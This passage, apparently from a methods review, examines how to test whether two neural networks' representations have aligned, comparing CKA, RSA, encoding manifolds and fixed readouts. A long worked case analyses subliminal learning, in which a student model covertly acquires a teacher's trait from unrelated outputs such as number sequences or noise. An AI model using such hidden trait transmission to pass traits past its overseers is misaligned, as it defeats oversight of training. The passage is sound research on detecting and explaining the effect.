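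An index can also pick up differences unrelated to what the networks learned. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs and then reconstruct them, from different random weights. The reconstruction weights can undo any invertible change to the compressed code, the same freedom that Braun and colleagues studied. With unlimited data and plain gradient descent, none of 500 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA. With weight decay, pairs reliably did so when trained on 4,096 or more examples. So a low CKA between two networks may result from training without weight decay, even if a refitted readout would perform equally well on both.

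### The same geometry with different units

CKA, RSA and the Procrustes distance all compare how two networks arrange their inputs. But neuroscientists often want to know what each neuron responds to and how the work is divided among neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that the usual indices can't show this.

Each row of the activation matrix contains all the units' responses to one input, and the rows determine what a readout can decode. Each column contains one unit's responses to all the inputs. Bertram and colleagues treat the columns as points, so that units with similar responses lie close together, and call the resulting shape the encoding manifold. The points form separate clusters in the retina, where neurons belong to distinct types, but a continuum in the primary visual cortex of mice.

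Two layers can have a CKA of 1 even when their individual units respond differently. Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds only to cats and one that responds only to dogs, so cats lie at $(1, 0)$ and dogs at $(0, 1)$. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees moves cats to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and dogs to $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The distance between cats and dogs stays the same, so CKA between the original and rotated layers is 1. But neither unit now responds to only one animal, and the second responds equally to both.

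To produce such a difference by training, Bertram and colleagues added a term to the loss of a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. The term pushed hidden units that preferred the same digit towards the same pattern of responses. They trained 20 networks with the term and 20 without it, and both groups reached about 98.5% accuracy. The table compares each group with the ordinary networks. Its fourth row gives the similarity of the encoding manifolds, computed from how well the distances between units in one network can be matched to those in another.

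| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes ($R^2$) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The first three measures showed no significant difference between the groups, while the similarity of the encoding manifolds fell by almost half. The networks with specialised units also relied on more separate pathways for each digit and were slightly worse at recognising blurred digits. So networks that are nearly identical by CKA can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, although the difference here was small.

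In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was also enough to bring the similarity scores close to their maximum. A high score can therefore come from a small and unrepresentative part of a population. Accuracy was sometimes more informative than the indices. On one set of recordings from the visual cortex, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy was 0.80 on a sample of neurons spread across the encoding manifold and 0.20 on a sample concentrated in a few places, while the correlation-based scores stayed high for both.

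A fixed readout without a map can't show whether two networks share this organisation either. Renumbering B's units could make the readout fail without changing the encoding manifold, and the readout can't detect differences outside the few directions it uses.

Bertram and colleagues consider the usual indices informative about how well a population can be read out with a given set of stimuli. They don't claim that the encoding manifold identifies the circuits that cause a network's behaviour. Their criticism matters if the claim is that B now computes its answers as A does, because that claim requires evidence about the units themselves. The weaker claim that B now arranges pictures as A does can be tested without knowing how the units divide the work.

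## A worked case: a student network read through a head it never trained

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. When they trained a second copy of the original model on those sequences, the copy's preference for owls grew. They also found this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The digit version is a good test case for claims that rest on a fixed readout.

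Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment with 100 random seeds. Each image passes through two hidden layers of 256 units. Two linear readouts, called heads, take the last hidden layer's output as input. The class head gives a score to each of the ten digits, and the auxiliary head produces three numbers that don't stand for anything.

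1. Two copies of the network, the teacher and the student, start from the same random weights.
2. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits with its class head. Nothing trains its auxiliary head.
3. The student trains on images of random noise until its three auxiliary outputs match the teacher's. It gets no digits, labels or class scores.
4. The student's class head, still at its random starting weights, classifies the MNIST test images.

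Guessing would give 10%. The students averaged 55.3%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

The teacher is network A, the student is network B, and the student's class head is a fixed readout whose weights date from before the change. Those weights were never trained on the teacher, but the teacher learned the digits with a head that started from the same weights. The ten weight vectors in that head start out nearly perpendicular, so training can move each digit's activations towards that digit's vector, with little need to turn the vectors themselves. The teacher's activations therefore adapt to the head, as in Hoffer and colleagues' networks with fixed classifiers. If the student's activations come to resemble the teacher's, the student's unchanged head should work on them too.

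Several of the earlier concerns don't apply here. No map is fitted between the networks, and the student trains without labels. The student's loss also doesn't include the class head, so training can't have fitted the student to that head directly.

### Which parts the two networks must share

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) tested which of the shared starting weights matter by giving one part of the student new random weights before training it. Their networks also had two hidden layers of 256 units, with ten auxiliary outputs unless they varied the number, and they averaged the results over 20 seeds.

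| Part of the student with new random weights | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's as the number of auxiliary outputs grows |
| First hidden layer, second, or both | Lower, but above chance with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much lower |
| Class head | Chance, however many auxiliary outputs there are |

So the hidden layers don't have to start out alike. In the most favourable conditions, a student with new hidden layers scored 96.82% and its teacher scored 96.86%. This student had 500 auxiliary outputs and trained on a million noise images in each of five epochs. Brockers and colleagues froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head.

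The last hidden layer has only 256 units, so 500 random auxiliary outputs determine all of its activations. A student that reproduces those outputs exactly on a noise image must have the teacher's activations for that image, in the teacher's coordinates. Training therefore pushed the student toward alignment on noise from the start, and the class head's accuracy shows that the alignment carries over to digits, which the student had never seen.

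Ten auxiliary outputs constrain only ten of the 256 directions. On average, ten random directions contain about 4% of the squared length of a class's weight vector, so a student with new hidden layers needs many outputs. A student that starts from the teacher's own weights can work with far fewer. As the number of noise images grew, accuracy with a single auxiliary output rose to about 83% and then declined.

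One output can't directly determine the activations along all nine directions that a ten-class head may use. But while both networks stay close to their common starting point, each noise image gives the student roughly one linear equation for how the teacher's weights have changed. Many images give many equations for the same weights, including those of the first layer, and the weights determine the activations in every direction.

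With only 1,000 noise images per epoch, adding auxiliary outputs stopped improving accuracy at about 29%. Brockers and colleagues attribute this to a noisy gradient. But at their default batch size, 1,000 images make only one training step per epoch, so these students may have had only five steps in total. Too little training could partly explain the plateau.

The student's design also matters. A convolutional student learned from a teacher without convolutions when the two shared only their heads. Students that were too narrow couldn't reproduce the teacher's outputs, and those that were too wide fitted the noise images without learning anything that carried over to digits.

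### When chance accuracy hides a changed representation

The last row of the table can't be evidence that the networks failed to align. The student's loss depends only on its auxiliary outputs, so the class head receives no gradient during this training and sends none back to the hidden layers. A student that starts with the same hidden layers and auxiliary head, and trains on the same noise images, therefore ends up with exactly the same activations whichever class head it has. One head may score over 90% on those activations and another 10%, but CKA with the teacher and any other comparison of the hidden layers would be the same for both.

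Brockers and colleagues prove that a new random class head scores 10% on average, whatever the student has learned. When the new weights are drawn independently, every reordering of the ten weight vectors is equally likely. For any image, each digit is then equally likely to get the highest score, so the correct digit gets it one time in ten. The argument does not depend on the hidden layers, so it holds even for a student that has copied the teacher perfectly.

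Chance accuracy through a redrawn head is therefore a false negative when used as a measure of alignment. Brockers and colleagues are right that subliminal learning requires a compatible class head, because they define it as above-chance accuracy through that head. But a student can learn the teacher's representation without a compatible head, and their theory treats the two as separate conditions.

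An incompatible head can also produce a false positive. Suppose the student's representations form one tight cluster per digit. A random head then assigns a digit to each cluster roughly at random, and its accuracy is the share of clusters it labels correctly. On this model, about a quarter of random heads would score 20% or more, and over a third would score zero. A single run at 20% is therefore very weak evidence of alignment, which is one reason to average over seeds.

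### Shared starting weights or shared heads

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, emphasize the shared start, which they argue gives the two networks a common coordinate system. They argue that training on noise then changes the student's first layer until its activations line up with the teacher's. Their networks had two hidden layers of 512 units and three auxiliary outputs. They froze some of the student's weights during training, or redrew them beforehand, and averaged the results over five seeds.

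| Change to the student | Accuracy | Accuracy without the change |
|---|---|---|
| First layer frozen | 15.2% | 42.3% |
| Output layer (both heads) frozen | 38.2% | 42.3% |
| Auxiliary head redrawn | 38.0% | 64.3% |
| Both heads redrawn | 9.3% | 64.3% |

Chauhan and Shah attribute the gap between the two baselines, 42.3% and 64.3%, to different seeds. A 22-point gap is large for averages over five runs, so small differences in this table mean little. But freezing the first layer had a large effect, and it appeared in all five seeds. The student could still change its second layer, but that didn't make up for the frozen first layer.

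The last row has the problem described above, because redrawing both heads means redrawing the class head. That alone brings accuracy to chance on average, even if the student's hidden layers have aligned perfectly. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the channel between the networks has closed entirely, but the result shows only that this class head can't use whatever came through the channel.

The paper's best evidence for a common coordinate system comes from students with several teachers. Each extra teacher started from its own random weights, and the student learned to match the average of the teachers' auxiliary outputs. With five teachers, those averages still carried about 1.84 bits of information about the digit, the same as with one, but the student's accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 19.8% with five. So the auxiliary outputs must not only contain information about the digit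 but also provide it in a form that fits the student's own weights.

But this doesn't settle what the teacher and student have to share. Whenever Chauhan and Shah gave a teacher different starting weights, its heads changed along with its hidden layers. Brockers and colleagues varied the two separately and found that shared heads can be enough. Their account seems better supported, and it also explains why a shared start looked essential to Chauhan and Shah. With only three auxiliary outputs, a student would recover very little unless its hidden layers started out similar to the teacher's.

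The effect of training the teacher too fast is similarly ambiguous. As Chauhan and Shah raised the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, its accuracy barely changed (96.2% to 94.8%), but the student's fell from 49.9% to 10.4%. They conclude that the teacher's weights had moved too far from the shared start for the student to follow. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found a matching pattern in an ordinary network trained for comparison with quantum ones. The student's accuracy rose as the teacher's weights moved away from their starting values, then fell once they had moved too far.

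But the teacher's class head also moves, while the student keeps the original. If the teacher's head turns far enough, the original will misclassify even a perfect copy of the teacher's activations. Chauhan and Shah measured this movement only at a learning rate of 0.0001, where the change in the head's weights was already 36% of their original size. At 0.01, some of the student's fall to chance could be another false negative. Brockers and colleagues have some evidence that the class head's movement is the smaller part of the problem. When very wide layers made both heads drift, freezing the auxiliary head prevented more of the damage than freezing the class head. However, wide layers and fast training may cause failures in different ways.

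### The kernel account

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) follow a single training step in each network to explain why a shared start helps. Let $J_c$ contain the derivatives of the class scores on a digit image with respect to the weights of the hidden layers, and $J_a$ the derivatives of the auxiliary outputs on a noise image with respect to the same weights. Let the column vector $e$ be the change in the class scores that lowers the teacher's loss fastest, which mainly raises the score of the correct digit.

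1. The teacher's step on the digit moves its weights in proportion to $J_c^{\top}e$.
2. Its auxiliary outputs on the noise image therefore change in proportion to $J_aJ_c^{\top}e$.
3. The student takes a step to reproduce that change, which moves its own weights in proportion to $J_a^{\top}J_aJ_c^{\top}e$.
4. The student's class scores on the digit then change in proportion to

$$J_c J_a^{\top} J_a J_c^{\top} e = M M^{\top} e, \qquad M = J_c J_a^{\top}.$$

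The product $e^{\top}MM^{\top}e$ equals $\lVert M^{\top}e\rVert^2$, which can't be negative. So, to a first approximation, copying the teacher's response to noise never moves the student's class scores against the teacher's correction, and usually moves them with it. The matrix $M$ links the two heads through the hidden layers, which is why Li and colleagues call theirs a kernel account. The rank of $M$ is at most the number of auxiliary outputs, so a narrow auxiliary head limits how much of the correction reaches the class scores.

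The guarantee covers one step, and the agreement over many steps is weak. Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each student training step with the direction that would have improved the student's digit classification. The cosine between the two averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the component the two directions shared, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the auxiliary outputs about as well as before.

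This intervention shows which part of training raises accuracy, which a correlation couldn't do. But Kitkana and Arora defined that part by the loss of the untouched class head. Removing it takes away the changes that affect this loss, but doesn't show whether the student came to resemble the teacher in other ways.

Li and colleagues tested their account on networks with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs.

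| Condition | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared start, ordinary training on noise | 75.16% |
| No training | 8.37% |
| Teacher from a different start | 9.52% |
| Student's hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| Student's heads frozen | 73.11% |

The fourth row had to equal the second, because the class scores can't change if the hidden layer is frozen and nothing trains the class head. The last row is more useful, because it shows that the student's auxiliary head needs hardly any change.

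From the third row, Li and colleagues conclude that a shared start is a strict prerequisite. A teacher from a different start would presumably have different heads as well, so this could be one more false negative. Their algebra doesn't require so strong a conclusion either. If the networks share their heads but not their hidden layers, $MM^{\top}$ becomes a product of two different matrices. The guarantee disappears, but the product can still favour the correct digit on average, which leaves room for what Brockers and colleagues observed. (The dispute extends to language models. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between models with different origins, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer doesn't require shared starting weights.)

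### A correlation of 0.98 with CKA

Chauhan and Shah also measured representations directly. They started the teacher from the student's starting weights plus $\lambda$ times a random perturbation of the same typical size, and tried 16 values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.5. For each value, they computed CKA between the networks' last hidden layers on 10,000 digit images. CKA and the student's accuracy fell together as $\lambda$ grew, with a correlation of 0.98. Accuracy had fallen about halfway when CKA was near 0.85, and was at chance when CKA was below about 0.70.

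These results don't show that alignment, as measured by CKA, produces the accuracy, because $\lambda$ affects both the hidden layers and the heads. As $\lambda$ grows, the hidden layers start further apart, which should lower CKA. The heads also start further apart, which lowers accuracy whether or not the hidden layers align. The expected cosine between the two networks' starting class heads is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, so it drops from 1 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0.71 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.55 at $\lambda = 1.5$.

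Any two quantities that decline steadily as the same parameter changes will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other. Over these 16 settings, the expected cosine between the heads has a correlation of −0.996 with $\lambda$ itself. We would therefore expect a correlation of 0.98 between CKA and accuracy if alignment caused the accuracy, but we might well see the same correlation if incompatible heads caused much of the decline in accuracy.

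In other results, accuracy and CKA did not track each other. In the experiment with the teacher's learning rate, accuracy fell to chance while CKA dropped only from 0.96 to 0.89. In the experiment with $\lambda$, a student with a CKA of 0.89 kept more than half of its gain. Networks of the same kind can therefore have the same CKA but quite different accuracies, so something besides CKA must affect accuracy. The class head is an obvious candidate, because Brockers and colleagues could bring accuracy to chance by redrawing it, which does not change CKA.

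Chauhan and Shah also don't report CKA before the student was trained on noise, so it isn't clear how much training raised it. The student and teacher share the same starting weights, so some of the 0.96 could have been there before training.

Their explanation may still be right. Both interventions, freezing the first layer and using multiple teachers, fit the idea that the student's hidden layers move towards the teacher's. The correlation adds less to that evidence than its size suggests.

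### Whether the student only became easier to read

The digits were probably easy to separate in the student's activations before it trained on noise, which is an unusually good reason to doubt that the training only made them easier to separate.

Linear probes can classify digits surprisingly well from an untrained network's features. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that the random layers of an untrained convolutional network for MNIST reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. A probe just before the classifier in Smith and colleagues' untrained digit network still scored 83%.

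If a refitted readout would score 83% or more on the untrained student, separability starts high and has little room to improve. Accuracy through the fixed head, meanwhile, rises from about 10% to 55%, or to 97% in the best case. The cosine, which measures direction in the earlier decomposition, starts close to zero, so nearly all of this gain must come from the cosine.

The argument depends on how accurate a refitted readout would be on the trained student, which somebody should measure. Brockers and colleagues, Chauhan and Shah, Li and colleagues, and Kitkana and Arora don't report it. Brockers and colleagues come closest. They froze a network's untrained hidden layers, trained only its class head on digits, and found that accuracy improved as the last hidden layer got wider. Since their teacher and student normally start out identical, this amounts to a refitted readout on the student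 *before* its training on noise.

Measuring accuracy through a refitted readout would also help to interpret students that learn only part of the task. Two students could both score 55% through their untouched heads and have quite different representations. If a refitted readout scored 95% on the first, that student would still separate the digits well, but largely in directions that the old head doesn't use. If a refitted readout scored 60% on the second, training on noise would have damaged that student's activations, and the old head would already be using almost all the information about the digits that a readout could recover.

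A constant shift in the activations is another possible cause, since it can favour some digits over others. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that an MNIST student's accuracy stayed near 10% when only its biases could change, so shifts learned this way are not enough.

Since a mere shift is unlikely and separation had little room to improve, the student's activations for digits must have moved towards the directions that the class head uses. Only the teacher's auxiliary outputs could have guided them there, so the rise in accuracy is good evidence that the student moved towards the teacher in those directions. It is better evidence than most fixed readouts provide, because accuracy started at chance and the student's training used neither the head nor the digits.

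Higher accuracy through the head is still evidence about only a small part of the layer. A ten-class head uses at most nine of the 256 directions, and a student with three auxiliary outputs may not have aligned in all nine. In a forum post they call speculative, zroe1 compared the weights of a student's last hidden layer with their starting values and found roughly as many strong new directions as the student had auxiliary outputs. If that holds generally, a student with three auxiliary outputs picks up about three new directions from its teacher, and any resemblance in the rest of the layer may come from the weights both networks started with.

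## A comparison that would support the claim

Suppose B is a copy of A that someone has since trained on other pictures, and A's readout scores 73% on B's activations. Researchers then train B further with an extra loss term that pulls its activations towards A's, and the readout's score rises to 82%. To conclude that the extra term aligned B with A, they have to rule out the other explanations for the nine-point gain, and some of that work has to happen before they train B further.

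### Decisions before the training

The researchers should state what they mean by alignment, which maps they permit between the networks, and which measure they will use to test for it. If alignment means shared coordinates, they permit no map and can measure the share of B's available separation ($d'$) that A's readout captures. If representations that differ only by a rotation count as aligned, they need a measure that rotations don't change, such as the accuracy of A's readout on B's representations after applying a rotation fitted without labels.

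If researchers choose a similarity index after the experiment, they can pick whichever result looks best. This is especially tempting because there are dozens of indices. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes this as a common failing of student papers and advises fixing one primary measure before the experiment. A free choice of map is an even bigger problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a map between a network and an algorithm always exists if the map can be flexible enough. In its experiments, complex maps could match networks to algorithms for tasks that the networks couldn't do.

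Next, the researchers freeze A's readout, its threshold, the layer it reads and the preprocessing, so that retuning cannot explain the gain. A shift in the scores relative to the threshold could still explain it, so they report both accuracy and AUC.

They also fit a new readout to B before training and another after it, with the same number of labelled pictures and the same penalty on large weights. If $d'$ grows by the same factor for the refitted readout as for the fixed one, B has only become easier to read.

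### A network without the treatment

Further training might have helped A's readout even without the extra loss term. The researchers therefore need a comparison network that starts from the same B and trains on the same pictures for the same number of steps, but without the term. If $a$ is the accuracy of A's readout, the effect of the term is

$$\big(a_{\text{treated}} - a_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(a_{\text{comparison}} - a_{\text{before}}\big).$$

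If A's readout gains nine points on the treated network and seven on the comparison network, the term accounts for only two of the nine points. The researchers make the same subtraction for every other measure. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) gives similar advice for comparing models with people and describes alignment as "inherently contrastive".

This comparison is necessary because similarity indices can drift during ordinary training. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each pair of networks, they measured how much variance the distances between pictures had in common. In the last layer, this shared variance was high after one pass through the data, then fell as the networks became more accurate. Kapoor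 and colleagues, who fitted a rotation between networks, found that alignment leveled off instead. If the index falls for the comparison network but stays level for the treated network, the treatment may have worked.

Starting two networks from the same weights doesn't guarantee that their training is the same. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of comparing a learning agent with a version that has an extra output head. If a single random seed controls the whole experiment, setting up the extra head uses up random numbers, so every later random choice differs between the two versions. Giving each component its own random generator avoids this.

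A second comparison network could show what the extra term aligned. It would be trained with the same term, but with A's activations shuffled among pictures of the same class. If A's readout gained nine points on this network too, then moving each class to the right place would be enough to produce the gain.

### Maps, directions and unfamiliar pictures

If the researchers' definition of alignment allows a map between the two networks' representations, they fit the map without labels, on pictures unrelated to the task, so that it can't learn the task. After training, they refit it by the same rule.

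They also test the opposite direction by training a readout on B, before and after the change, and applying it to A. A doesn't change, so a higher AUC can't come from A becoming easier to read. If all of B's clusters merely tighten by the same factor, the direction of B's best readout stays the same, and so does its AUC on A.

A single readout tests very little of a layer, so the researchers should add readouts for other properties, such as colour, size and viewing angle. If only the original readout improves, B has come to match A on just one distinction. For comparisons between language models, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) also recommends changing the reference model, varying the number of canonical correlations, and repeating the analysis on an equal number of randomly chosen units.

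To rule out a shared shortcut, researchers can test the networks on pictures in which the likely shortcuts no longer match the class, such as boats on dry land.

Finally, they report a similarity index, calibrated separately before and after training. They should also compute it after subtracting each class's average activations. In the last layer of Mehrer and colleagues' networks, distances between class averages shared 88% of their variance across networks, but distances between individual pictures shared 44%. An index can therefore rise because the class averages move further apart and dominate the distances. With the averages removed, CKA depends only on how the pictures are arranged within their classes, and it doesn't change if every cluster shrinks by the same factor.

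### What counts as one result

A test set of 10,000 pictures gives a precise accuracy for one network, with a standard error of about 0.4 points at 82%. But the claim that a treatment aligns networks is about what would happen if someone trained more of them, and testing one network on 10,000 pictures is only one trial of the treatment. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of counting each picture as a trial pseudoreplication.

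Mehrer and colleagues' results show how much a network's representations can depend on its starting weights. Their ten networks all scored between 84.4% and 85.9%, but the networks' last layers shared only 44% of their variance. Networks trained on entirely different pictures of the same classes differed by about as much. Mehrer and colleagues therefore recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and drawing conclusions from groups of them.

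Each repetition should train a new B, then a treated and a comparison version of it, and record one difference between the two versions. Suppose five repetitions give differences of 15, 2, 9, 1 and 13 points. The average is 8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 16. Treating every picture as a separate trial would give an interval of roughly half a point either side of 8, which is far too narrow. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses the better method, treating the random seed as the unit and analysing paired differences. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 runs and considers 30 comfortable.

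Comparing networks in pairs doesn't increase the number of independent results. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so one unusual network affects a fifth of the data. If every repetition uses the same A, the results show only that the treatment aligns networks with that particular A.

### Four invented networks

The networks in this table are invented. In all four, the accuracy of A's readout rises from 73% to 82% after the treatment. Each row averages many repetitions, and the task has two equally common classes.

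| Invented network | Refitted accuracy | Gain of A's readout on the comparison network | Accuracy of A's readout behind a label-free rotation | Calibrated CKA within classes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 84% → 84% | 1 point | 76% → 83% | 0.30 → 0.45 | The treatment aligned B with A |
| Beech | 84% → 84% | 1 point | 83% → 83% | 0.45 → 0.45 | B turned towards A's coordinates, but its arrangement of the pictures is no closer to A's |
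| Cedar | 84% → 93% | 1 point | 76% → 85% | 0.30 → 0.30 | B became easier to read |
| Elm | 84% → 84% | 9 points | 76% → 83% | 0.30 → 0.45 | B aligned with A, but would have done so without the treatment |

Beech counts as a success if alignment means shared coordinates, but as a failure if networks that differ by a rotation already count as aligned. Researchers who hadn't chosen a definition in advance could report either success or failure.

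After the treatment, Cedar's accuracy is nine points higher, with or without the rotation. A label-free map such as this rotation doesn't correct for separability, but the refitted readout does. A's readout captures about 62% of the available $d'$ on Cedar both before and after the treatment, whereas on Ash the share rises from 62% to 92%.

The verdict on Elm assumes that the comparison network's CKA also rose. Real results will often be mixed. For example, if Ash's refitted accuracy had risen to 88%, the share of $d'$ would have gone from 62% to 78%, so B would have become both better aligned and easier to read. Ash would also need to pass the tests with other readouts and with unfamiliar pictures before anyone claimed that the whole layer had aligned.

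### Whether two readouts agree on each input

Two readouts can reach the same accuracy by getting different inputs right. If each classifies 82% of inputs correctly in a two-class task and their errors are unrelated, they give the same answer to only about 70% of inputs. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* points out that a model of human vision can match a person's accuracy while getting different inputs right if the two rely on different features.

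One option is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses to compare networks with people. It measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same inputs, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. It is usually calculated as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, but the highest possible kappa depends on the two accuracies. Suppose A's readout scores 90% on A. If it scores 73% on B, kappa can't exceed 0.46, and if it scores 82%, the limit is 0.67. Kappa could therefore rise just because accuracy did. Kappa is also noisy, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that it isn't stable enough to resolve differences between models.

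Sebastian and Geisler (2018), in *Decision-variable correlation*, separate agreement from accuracy. They assume that each observer computes a score for every input and compares it with a threshold. Six quantities describe the two observers' joint performance: a $d'$ and a threshold for each observer, and a correlation between their scores within each of the two classes.

The correlation between the two readouts' scores must be computed within each class. If two readouts each have a $d'$ of 2 and agree only on the class, their scores still have a correlation of 0.5 over all inputs, because both give higher scores to the same class. Within each class, the correlation is zero.

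Sebastian and Geisler estimated the correlations from people's choices. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, calculate them from activations:

1. Take two classes, such as cars and chairs, and reduce each network's activations to their 25 main components.
2. In each network, find the linear direction that best separates the classes. A picture's position along it is its score.
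3. Correlate the two networks' scores within each class.
4. Correct for noise, then average over all classes and pairs of classes.

For the correction, they split each network's units into two halves and compute scores from each half. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the correlations between the two halves of A and between the two halves of B, and let $r_{\text{cross}}$ be the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of A and a half of B. The corrected value is

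$$\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}} .$$

If $r_A = 0.64$, $r_B = 0.81$ and $r_{\text{cross}} = 0.36$, the result is 0.5.

This correction makes sense for brain recordings, because neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, but it is harder to justify for artificial networks. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* divides each person's score into a response to the stimulus shared by both people, a response specific to that person, and noise. A network without randomness has no such noise. Its two halves can differ only because they respond to pictures differently, or because the researchers estimated the directions from too few pictures. The correction could therefore hide real differences, so it would be wise to report the uncorrected correlation too.

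Qian and colleagues applied the method to recordings from two macaques that had looked at 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object. They used 100 neurons per monkey from V4 and IT, two visual areas involved in recognising objects.

| What they compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and networks trained to resist adversarial examples | 0.27 |
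| Monkeys and networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, with one another | 0.69 |
| Each monkey and the raw pixels of the pictures | 0.15 and 0.20 |

Among the 43 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet agreed less with the monkeys (correlation −0.70). Qian and colleagues found the same trend in recordings from another monkey viewing different pictures. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't have to bring closer agreement on individual inputs. But these networks differed in design, and each had its own readout, so the result doesn't show what usually happens when one network's accuracy through a fixed readout rises.

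The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Raw pixels agreed with the monkeys to some extent, so the relevant baseline is above zero. That agreement probably arose because the pictures were simple enough to tell a car from a chair by its outline. The main dataset included only two monkeys, so 0.57 is a rough estimate of how well two brains normally agree.

Researchers with a fixed readout can use the same idea without fitting any new directions. Within each class, they can correlate the scores A's readout gives on A with the scores it gives on B, before and after the change. A higher correlation means that the networks agree more closely on, for example, which chairs look most like cars. If Cedar's nine-point gain in accuracy came from all its clusters tightening by the same factor, this correlation wouldn't change.

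### Swapping part of one network's activations into another

Two networks can give similar scores to the same inputs and still use their activations differently. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) tests for such differences by moving part of one network's activations into another and checking whether the second network then behaves as it should.

Most of Grant's networks learned to count. A network received between 1 and 20 items, one at a time, followed by a trigger symbol, and then had to produce the same number of responses and stop. Suppose B has received five items and A has received two. If the networks store the count in the same way, giving B the relevant part of A's activations should make B continue as if it had received two items.

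1. Each network gets its own rotation, $Q_A$ or $Q_B$, which may also change the overall scale. The rotations should gather everything that affects behaviour into the first few coordinates.
2. The experimenter replaces those coordinates in B with A's, leaves B's other coordinates alone, and rotates the result back:

$$\hat h_B = Q_B^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big].$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations, written as columns, and $D$ keeps the first few coordinates and sets the rest to zero.

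3. B continues from $\hat h_B$. Training adjusts the rotations, but not the networks, until B's output fits the count that came from A.
4. The same two rotations also have to work for swaps from B to A, and for swaps between two moments within one network. Grant tests all four directions on new swaps and reports the worst result.

This is a stricter test than stitching, which replaces the whole layer. A stitching map needs to find only one workable pattern of activations for each answer, and it can use parts of A's activations that A does not use. In a swap, the coordinates from A have to work with the rest of B's layer. Grant compared recurrent networks, which update one list of activations after each symbol. Between networks trained from different random weights, stitching was almost perfect even with a map of rank two, but swaps needed at least four coordinates.

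Swaps worked well between these recurrent networks. They worked poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer, even though both did the task almost perfectly and CKA and RSA gave fairly high similarity scores. This is because, as earlier work found, the transformer recomputes the count from the earlier symbols at each step, so changing its activations at one step doesn't change the count it uses later.

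Grant also found that networks trained to count, to round to a multiple of three, or to take remainders represented numbers differently. In a test with language models, swaps worked better between two models trained to write toxic text than between a toxic and a nontoxic model. But nontoxic models matched toxic models about as well as they matched one another. The counting tasks were simple and Grant trained only a few networks on each, so the results mainly show that the method can detect differences that other measures miss.

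The method shares a weakness with task loss matching, because training fits the rotations to the behaviour that the test then measures. Testing on new swaps helps, but those swaps come from the same task. Researchers would therefore need to run the search on the original B, the treated B and the comparison network, and look for an improvement that appears only in the treated B.

Swaps can also create activations that a network would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a class's activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Such a point does no harm if the later layers ignore the difference, but it may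 activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and these can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made the swapped activations more natural without making the swaps less successful.

### When the readout only needs to work

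Many people who reuse a readout don't need to know whether two representations have aligned. For example, a company that updates its language model might want to keep using its old probe to flag unsafe prompts. It doesn't matter why the probe works, so the company can skip the comparison network, the similarity indices, the test in the opposite direction, the readouts for other properties and the swaps. It needs a refitted probe only to measure how much accuracy it would gain by retraining the old one. It can even use labels to fit a map, as long as it tests the result on new prompts.

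The comparison still has to test the probe at the threshold that will be used in practice, because the AUC can stay the same while false alarms multiply, as they did for Tsatsos's probes on harmless requests. It should also include the kinds of prompts users will send after the update, which may differ from those in the original test set.

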